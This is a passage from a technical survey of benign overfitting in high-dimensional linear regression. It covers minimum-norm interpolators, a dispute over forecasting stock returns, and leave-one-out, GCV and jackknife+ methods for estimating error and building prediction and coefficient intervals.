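For the Euclidean norm, q = 2 and the conditions become s²N ≪ n ≪ N. The total weak variance, s²N, must be much smaller than n, and the number of weak directions, N, must be much larger than n, as in Bartlett and colleagues.

The spiked example satisfies these conditions for the Euclidean norm, since 100 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 1,000,000. For the ℓ∞ norm, q = 1 and the first condition fails, because it would require 10⁸ ≪ 1,000. With a million weak features and ‖θ‖ = σ = 1, the data can be fitted exactly with no coefficient larger than about 0.006. The minimum-ℓ∞ solution therefore keeps the strong coefficient below about 0.006 too, although its true value is 1, and misses almost the entire signal. So data that are benign for gradient descent need not be benign for an optimiser that implicitly minimises a different norm.

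The extension stops at p = 1. With Gaussian features, the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit can still vanish as the number of features per sample grows. For features that take two values ±s, however, the same paper constructs noise for which the excess risk is at least σ² log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With enough features, every pattern of signs across the n samples appears as a column of X. The ℓ1 norm needed to fit the residuals then depends only on the largest one, so the most extreme noise value determines the fit. The construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, far more than any real data set with more than a few dozen samples could have, so it mainly shows that the Gaussian ℓ1 results do not automatically carry over to other distributions.

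Benign overfitting can occur even when the samples are dependent. Jones and Whiteley (2025), in *Generalisation and benign over-fitting for linear regression onto random functional covariates*, study data in which each sample has an unobserved location z_i and each feature is a random function evaluated at that location, plus measurement noise of variance σ_x². The samples are dependent because they share the same random functions, and the label depends on the location instead of the observed features. When p is large, the scaled matrix XXᵀ/p is close to σ_x²·I plus a kernel matrix that measures how similar the locations are. The measurement noise in the features acts as a ridge penalty, as the weak directions do in the spiked example. Assuming only finite fourth moments, they obtain benign overfitting when p grows fast enough relative to n. They also predicted the latitude of cities from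 temperature records, and the predictions improved as the records got longer.

These results matter for neural networks because very wide networks behave approximately like linear models with a huge number of features. Bartlett and colleagues note that the eigenvalues can decay slowly in these models, as their conditions require. But their theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent variables, and the features of these networks are not.

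### A dispute about predicting stock returns

Forecasting stock returns is a practical case where benign overfitting is easy to misread. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) forecast monthly returns on the US stock market with up to 12,000 random features built from 15 standard predictors, using training windows as short as 12 months. They reported that performance on new data improved as the number of features grew, and called this a "virtue of complexity".

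Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reproduce double descent on the same kind of data but argue that the second descent does not show that the model has found a signal. If all the true coefficients are zero, the excess risk is just V, which with isotropic features falls to zero as features are added. The model's risk then falls towards that of the historical average return, but never below it.

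Their data fit this account. With 12,000 features and 12-month windows, the interpolator's squared error from 1931 to 2020 was about 1% higher than that of the historical average. A trading strategy based on its forecasts earned a significant return after adjusting for market risk, with a t-statistic of 3.18, but this fell to 1.46 when Guo and colleagues also adjusted for a strategy based on the historical average alone. When they chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation, it was set to the largest available value, 10⁹, in 48% of months, effectively discarding the predictors. They also replaced the predictors with blocks from randomly chosen periods, which destroys any link to the returns. The risk-adjusted return from the real predictors was only at the 33rd percentile of those from the scrambled versions.

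Guo and colleagues trace the earlier finding partly to Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's choice to leave out the intercept and not centre the features. This let the model reproduce the historical average through its coefficients. Centring the features removed the forecasting ability. The average over the previous 12 months helped to time the market before 1975 but not afterwards, and the model's performance declined in the same way.

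Nagel (2025) instead links the forecasts to a momentum strategy that bets on recent returns and scales the bets by volatility, while Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that strategies based on the volatility of the predictors describe them better. Guo and colleagues also tested these strategies and found no significant gain over the historical average in any period. A t-statistic of 1.46 does not rule out a small real effect, and their theory assumes independent errors, an assumption that monthly returns with changing volatility violate. The historical average is still the right benchmark, because here it plays the role of predicting zero, which an interpolator with vanishing variance can match without learning anything.

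## Estimating the distribution from data that are fitted exactly

The distributions above depend on σ², θ and Σ, which someone with a single data set usually does not know. With fewer features than samples, the training residuals give an unbiased estimate of σ², ‖y − Xθ̂‖²/(n − p). This estimate fails for an interpolator with p > n, because the residuals are all zero and n − p is negative. The leave-one-out errors are not zero, however, and a single fit is enough to compute all of them.

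### Leave-one-out residuals from one fit

Write K = XXᵀ and w = K⁻¹y, so that θ̂ = Xᵀw. The derivation of the limiting risk gave w_i = e_i/‖r_i‖², where e_i is the leave-one-out residual of sample i and r_i is the part of x_i orthogonal to the other training inputs. Since 1/‖r_i‖² is the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹,

e_i = [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii.

For the earlier training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), this gives e_1 = y_1 − y_2/2. Direct calculation gives the same result, because the model fitted to the second sample alone is (0, 1, 1)·y_2/2, which predicts y_2/2 at the first input.

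Shen and colleagues derive the formula from their result that leaving out a sample projects θ̂ onto the span of the remaining inputs. Hastie and colleagues had derived it earlier from ridge regression. A ridge fit to labels y has fitted values Ly, with L = K(K + nηI)⁻¹, and its leave-one-out residuals are the training residuals divided by 1 − L_ii. At η = 0 this ratio is 0/0. But I − L = nη(K + nηI)⁻¹, so the factor nη cancels from the numerator and denominator before η goes to zero.

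Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each L_ii by the average tr(L)/n. For the interpolator, this means dividing every w_i by the average diagonal entry of K⁻¹, and the mean of the squared results is

GCV = n‖K⁻¹y‖² / (tr K⁻¹)².

Han and Xu use the same quantities to estimate the parameters of the equivalent ridge problem. They estimate the implicit ridge κ by 1/tr(K⁻¹) and the noise level s by ‖K⁻¹y‖/tr(K⁻¹). GCV is therefore n times the square of the estimate of s. Neither estimate requires knowing Σ.

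### What their mean square estimates

As in the derivation of the limiting risk, the mean of the e_i² estimates σ² + R, not σ². In the running example it tends to 2.5. With n = 100, p = 200 and Gaussian features, it averages 2.495, while the full model's expected squared error on a new label is 2.510. They differ slightly because each leave-one-out model is fitted to only 99 samples.

Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, prove that GCV converges to the squared prediction error of the fitted model, almost surely, in the proportional regime. They assume

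- a linear model whose noise has slightly more than four finite moments;
- inputs Σ^{1/2}z, where the entries of z are independent, identically distributed and have slightly more than four finite moments;
- eigenvalues of Σ between two positive constants;
- a bounded ‖θ‖.

The convergence is uniform over a range of ridge penalties that includes zero and some negative values, provided p/n does not tend to one. They also show that GCV and the leave-one-out mean square have the same limit, even if the true relationship is not linear. In their simulation with n = 6,000 and p = 12,000, both estimates were close to the true error at every penalty, whether the signal lay along the strongest or the weakest direction of Σ.

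In small samples, the estimate is much noisier than it would be if the residuals were independent. In the running example with Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of GCV is about 7.5/√n, or 0.75 at n = 100, compared with 0.35 for independent errors with the same variance. The leave-one-out residuals are not independent because K⁻¹ gives most weight to the few directions in which the training inputs vary least, and the noise in those directions affects many residuals at once.

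### The noise variance on its own

Some intervals require a separate estimate of σ². With the inputs held fixed, σ² cannot be estimated without an assumption about θ. X has rank n, so some θ produces any given vector of label means, and variation that looks like noise could come entirely from the signal.

Shen and colleagues propose an estimator that errs on the safe side. Let D be the diagonal part of K⁻¹, so that e = D⁻¹K⁻¹y. If the labels were pure noise, the expected sum of the e_i² would be σ² times the sum of the squared entries of D⁻¹K⁻¹. Dividing by that sum gives

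σ̂² = ‖e‖² / ‖D⁻¹K⁻¹‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F² denotes the sum of squared entries. With a signal, the numerator also contains ‖D⁻¹K⁻¹Xθ‖², which is never negative, so σ̂² is too large on average. The corresponding estimator for p < n has no such bias, because the matrix that replaces K⁻¹ maps Xθ to zero.

For Gaussian features in the proportional regime, the denominator is close to n/(1 − df2/n), so σ̂² tends to

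(1 − df2/n)(σ² + R) = σ² + (1 − df2/n)B.

The bias is the average squared shift of the predictions, where the shift is the part of the error that remains after averaging over training sets. In the running example, σ̂² tends to 1.25 instead of 1, and with ten times as many features as samples it tends to 1.81. The mean squared label, a cruder conservative estimate, tends to 2 in both cases. The shift can be very small if the signal lies along a few strong directions. In the spiked example with n = 1,000 and a million weak directions, the same formula gives a bias of less than 1% of σ².

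Their simulations show the same contrast. With p = 200 and n from 25 to 175, the average bias was positive throughout for independent standard normal features and close to zero for a spiked covariance.

A consistent estimate is possible if Σ is known and the features are Gaussian. Lahiry and Tieplova (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models*, estimate signal strength and noise variance together by matching moments. For isotropic features and independent samples, their equations reduce to

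estimate of ‖θ‖² = (‖Xᵀy‖² − p‖y‖²) / (n(n + 1)),

estimate of σ² = ‖y‖²/n − estimate of ‖θ‖².

Both are exactly unbiased, and neither uses a fitted model. They work because a feature with a nonzero coefficient correlates with the labels more than chance would produce, and summing this excess over all features gives a measure of ‖θ‖². With n = 100 in the running example, however, the estimate of σ² has a standard deviation of 0.45 around the true value of 1, compared with 0.045 at n = 10,000.

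### Prediction intervals for a new label

An interval for a new label y0 requires the distribution of y0 − x0ᵀθ̂, which includes the label noise. Leave-one-out residuals approximate the distribution of this error directly, so σ² does not have to be estimated separately. Patil and colleagues showed in 2022 that the residuals recover the whole distribution, not only its mean square. In the proportional regime, under mild conditions on the labels and features, the histogram of suitably reweighted residuals converges to the distribution of out-of-sample errors for almost every training set. This holds for both the leave-one-out and the GCV weights, including when the penalty is zero.

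Han and Xu show that ridge training residuals behave like test errors shrunk by the factor η/κ_η, which suggests why reweighting is enough. The GCV denominator 1 − tr(L)/n converges to the same factor, so dividing the residuals by it restores the scale of the test errors without changing the shape of the distribution.

A 95% interval can be built by adding the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the e_i, all computed from one fit, to the prediction x0ᵀθ̂. Patil and colleagues prove that intervals from consistent quantile estimates have asymptotically exact coverage given the training data. This is stronger than correct coverage on average over training sets, which would allow intervals from some fitted models to cover too little if those from others covered too much.

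In the running example with Gaussian noise, the interval tends to ±3.10 around the prediction. Normal quantiles with the GCV variance would give the same result, but they are inaccurate when the label noise is not normal and makes up most of the error. For example, if the noise is ±1 with equal probability and R is only 0.1, normal quantiles give ±2.06, while the true 95% range is ±1.52.

With 100 samples, the 2.5% quantile depends on the two or three most extreme residuals, and its standard error would be about 0.4 even if the residuals were independent. A normal interval based on GCV is also noisy, because the GCV estimate is. The interval shrinks to ±2.59 and covers about 90% of new labels if GCV is one standard deviation too low, and it covers about 97% if GCV is one standard deviation too high.

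A guarantee for finite samples is available from the jackknife+, a method that Barber, Candès and colleagues published in 2021. It needs the prediction of every left-out model at x0, and Shen and colleagues give a formula that avoids refitting. In the notation used here, the model without sample i predicts

x0ᵀθ̂ − a_i e_i,

where a_i is the weight of label i in the original prediction. The interval runs from a low quantile of x0ᵀθ̂ − a_ie_i − |e_i| to a high quantile of x0ᵀθ̂ − a_ie_i + |e_i|. For independent samples from any one distribution, an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α has actual coverage of at least 1 − 2α. This is an average over training sets, and the guaranteed level for a nominal 95% interval is only 90%.

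All these guarantees also hold only on average over test inputs, and the coverage is lower where the true value is large. In the running example, the range of ±3.10 contains only about 86% of new labels for inputs whose true value is 3.

The residuals can also give an estimate of the joint distribution of a new label and its prediction. In *Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles*, Patil and LeJeune (2024) do this for averages of ridge fits on randomly compressed features. They pair each label y_i with a corrected prediction, y_i minus the reweighted residual. The empirical distribution of these pairs converges to the joint distribution, without any model of how labels depend on features. At zero penalty the correction is again 0/0, so they suggest computing it at small positive and negative penalties and interpolating.

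The joint distribution can be used to estimate the best factor for rescaling the interpolator, which Freeman estimated from held-out samples. In the running example, the slope of a regression of the labels on the corrected predictions tends to 1/3, the best factor found earlier. Rescaling the predictions by this slope shortens the 95% interval for a new label from ±3.10 to ±2.65.

### Intervals for the regression function

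An interval for the true value x0ᵀθ should leave out the noise in the new label. The squared error averaged over test inputs is R, which one can estimate by subtracting an estimate of σ² from GCV. With Gaussian features, this estimate is enough to construct the interval because the errors across inputs are normal. Otherwise, knowing σ² is not enough, because the distribution of leave-one-out residuals combines the model's errors with the label noise, and separating them requires the whole noise distribution.

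Shen and colleagues tested a different kind of interval, which uses the variance for fixed inputs:

x0ᵀθ̂ ± 1.645 σ̂‖a‖.

Its nominal coverage is 90%. They used p = 200, standard normal noise and 10,000 repetitions, and recorded how often the interval contained the expected new label:

| n | Coverage, normal features | Average length | Coverage, spiked features | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
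| 25 | 64% | 1.58 | 89% | 1.30 |
| 50 | 72% | 2.35 | 90% | 2.06 |
| 100 | 85% | 3.65 | 90% | 2.91 |
| 150 | 88% | 5.72 | 90% | 3.72 |
| 200 | 86% | 109.6 | 90% | 4.26 |

The limiting formulas for isotropic features with ‖θ‖² = σ² = 1 give similar numbers. At n = 100 they predict a length of 3.68 and coverage of 87%, and at n = 50 a length of 2.37 and coverage of 75%. The interval's width accounts for label noise but not for the missed signal (I − P)θ, which has variance B across test inputs. As n falls, B grows while the variance from noise shrinks, so the coverage drops. The upward bias of σ̂² partly offsets this by widening the interval. With the true σ², the predicted coverage at n = 100 would be 82%.

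With spiked features, the missed signal is small and coverage is close to 90% at every sample size. This result depends on the total variance of the weak directions. In the earlier spiked example, coverage at one input was only 12%.

### Debiased intervals for coefficients

The equivalent ridge estimator provides a way to remove the shrinkage, because multiplying it by Σ⁻¹(Σ + κI) gives θ + sΣ^{−1/2}g. Han and Xu therefore define the debiased estimate

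θ̂ᵈ = (Σ + κI)Σ⁻¹θ̂,

and the 95% interval for θ_j is θ̂ᵈ_j ± 1.96 ŝ√[(Σ⁻¹)_jj]. It requires Σ, but it does not require σ² separately, because s² = (σ² + R)/n. The interval treats missed signal as noise, and GCV measures the two together.

In the running example with n = 100, the debiased estimate is 2θ̂ and the interval is ±0.31. If the signal is spread evenly, every true coefficient has size 0.071. A 5%-level test of whether such a coefficient is zero would reject in only about 7% of training sets. The intervals are valid but too wide to be informative about a single coefficient.

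The interval length is proportional to ŝ and GCV equals nŝ², so the ridge penalty that minimises GCV also gives the shortest intervals. Han and Xu's Theorem 4.3 applies to penalties from zero upwards. It shows that, with high probability, tuning by GCV or by k-fold cross-validation with suitably growing k gives interval lengths close to the shortest possible and covers a fraction of coefficients close to the nominal level. The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian features and noise, eigenvalues of Σ between two positive constants, and a signal that is neither too small nor in a small exceptional set.

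In the running example, the best penalty reduces R from 1.5 to 0.78, so tuning shortens the intervals by about 16%. If the labels have no noise, zero penalty is close to the best choice for most signals, and the intervals' width comes entirely from the part of the signal that the fit misses. In their simulations, average coverage and interval length after tuning were close to those with the ideal penalty.

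Theorem 4.3 concerns the fraction of all coefficients covered, and the coverage of a particular coefficient can differ. Suppose the features are isotropic and the whole signal lies in the first coefficient. The equivalent estimator understates the variance along the signal (1.25 instead of 1.5, in the units used earlier), so a nominal 95% interval for θ_1 covers it in about 93% of training sets. With 200 coefficients, this lower coverage has almost no effect on the average.

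Debiasing also gives an interval for x0ᵀθ at a given input, but at a high price. At a typical input in the running example, the debiased prediction has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, because correcting the shrinkage doubles the scatter. For comparison, the 95% half-widths in that example are:

| Target | Half-width | What the interval needs |
|---|---|---|
| new label at a random input | 3.10 | σ² + R |
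| regression function at a random input | 2.40 | R, so σ² by itself |
| projected value x0ᵀPθ, inputs fixed | 1.96 | σ² by itself |
| regression function at a given input, debiased | 4.38 | σ² + R and Σ |
| one coefficient, n = 100 | 0.31 | σ² + R and Σ |

The true values x0ᵀθ lie within ±1.96 for 95% of inputs, so the debiased interval for the regression function is less informative than the typical size of the signal.

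### Why k-fold cross-validation is biased

The usual way to estimate prediction error is to split the data into k parts, often 5 or 10, and predict each part with a model fitted to the others. Each model is fitted to only (1 − 1/k)n samples. In classical problems the difference is negligible, but in the proportional regime it changes p/n and therefore the limiting risk. Patil and LeJeune note that the method is inconsistent in high dimensions for small or moderate k.

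With k = 5, the models in the running example have p/n = 2.5 instead of 2, and the estimated squared error on a new label tends to 2.27 instead of the true value of 2.5. With k = 10 it tends to 2.37. The estimate can be badly wrong close to the interpolation threshold. For p = 1.1n, the true error is 11.1, but 5-fold cross-validation gives 3.9 because it fits the models to fewer samples, which moves them away from the peak. The estimates are too optimistic in these examples because extra samples raise the risk, and they are too pessimistic where extra samples lower it.

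More folds reduce this bias but make the estimate noisier. With k folds, the two effects contribute terms of order 1/k and roughly √(k/n) to Han and Xu's error bound for the tuned penalty, and these balance when k is of order n^(1/3). In their simulations, the penalty chosen with k = 5 performed nearly as well as the ideal one, and using the larger k from the theory improved it little. A biased estimate of the error can still lead to a good penalty, because the risk changes slowly near its minimum.

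### Heavy-tailed and dependent data

GCV divides all the w_i by the same number, which is accurate only if the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are nearly equal. They differ when the inputs have random scales. If x_i = √s_i z_i, where s_i is the random scale, then [K⁻¹]_ii is roughly proportional to 1/s_i, and GCV gives too little weight to the errors at large inputs, which are the largest errors. When the inputs follow a multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the true squared error in the running example is 4.5, but GCV tends to 2.83.

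Luo and colleagues prove the general result for ridge regression on the rotation-invariant feature matrices described earlier. GCV is consistent for independent, well-behaved samples because their singular values satisfy an identity, and its bias grows as the singular values deviate from that identity. They say that leave-one-out cross-validation also fails for both heavy tails and dependence, but if the samples are independent, the leave-one-out mean square is correct on average however heavy the tails, because each error is measured on a sample left out of the fit. For the t distribution above, it converges slowly because the squared errors have infinite variance.

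Dependence between samples defeats leave-one-out too. Take the earlier series in which each input repeats part of the previous one, with ρ = 0.5. A left-out input is 0.4 times the sum of its two neighbours plus an independent part with 60% of the variance. The neighbours remain in the training set, where the model's errors are just their label noise. The squared leave-one-out residual therefore averages

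1 + 2 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 2.17 = 2.62,

and GCV has the same limit. A new independent input has a squared error of 3.17, and the next input in the series has 2.88. No single number could be right for both.

Luo and colleagues first estimate ‖θ‖² and σ², then insert them into the formula for the risk. For each positive penalty, the mean squared training residual tends to a known combination of ‖θ‖² and σ², whose coefficients depend only on the singular values of X. Two penalties would be enough to solve for both unknowns, but a least-squares fit over a grid of penalties is more stable. They prove that the estimates are consistent. Their risk estimate covers only positive penalties, but the estimates of ‖θ‖² and σ² do not depend on which model one uses afterwards, so one can also insert them into the interpolator's formulas for B and V. Luo and colleagues assume that the direction of the signal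 is unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. They note that this assumption often fails in practice and give an extension for signals aligned with a few leading directions.

The same kind of data also breaks the standard debiasing of coefficients. With Σ = I, the standard correction multiplies the interpolator by 1 + 1/tr(K⁻¹). For the t distribution and p = 2n this factor tends to 1.33, although the interpolator keeps only half of each coefficient on average, so the corrected estimates are still a third too small. Li and Sur choose the correction from the eigenvalues of XᵀX instead. For ridge regression, they set it so that the corrected estimate keeps, on average over all directions, exactly the whole signal. Letting the penalty go to zero in their formula gives

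θ̂ᵈ = (p/n)θ̂,

which is a factor of 2 here, as required. This explains their simulations described earlier, in which the standard correction failed and theirs did not. The method does not need Σ.

It does need a signal without a preferred direction relative to the data and a spectrum without isolated large eigenvalues. Otherwise it can fail badly, as in the spiked example, where the interpolator keeps 91% of a strong coefficient even though p/n is about 1,000. Li and Sur handle such cases by treating the leading directions separately with principal components regression, which fits the labels to the few combinations of features that vary most. They also provide a test for whether the signal is aligned with those directions.

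Lahiry and Tieplova, in a paper posted in November 2026, study features that differ in their dependence over time, a case Li and Sur's method does not cover. Their features are independent Gaussian series in a fixed number of groups, and each group has its own known autoregressive coefficient, the share of a value that carries over to the next time step. They multiply the ridge estimates in each group by a separate factor and prove that the errors of any fixed set of coefficients are jointly normal in the limit. Unlike Han and Xu's guarantee, this result applies to each chosen coefficient and not just to the average. The variance depends on σ² and the signal strength of every group, which they estimate by the method of moments with errors of order p^(−1/2).

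They tested the intervals' normal approximation with 500 samples and 250 features in three groups, with autoregressive coefficients of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Over 2,000 repetitions, the quantiles of the standardised errors closely matched normal quantiles over most of the range. A second test with 1,000 samples and 500 features gave similar results. Both simulations have twice as many samples as features, although their theorem allows more features than samples. The proof requires a fixed positive penalty, so the theorem does not cover the interpolator.
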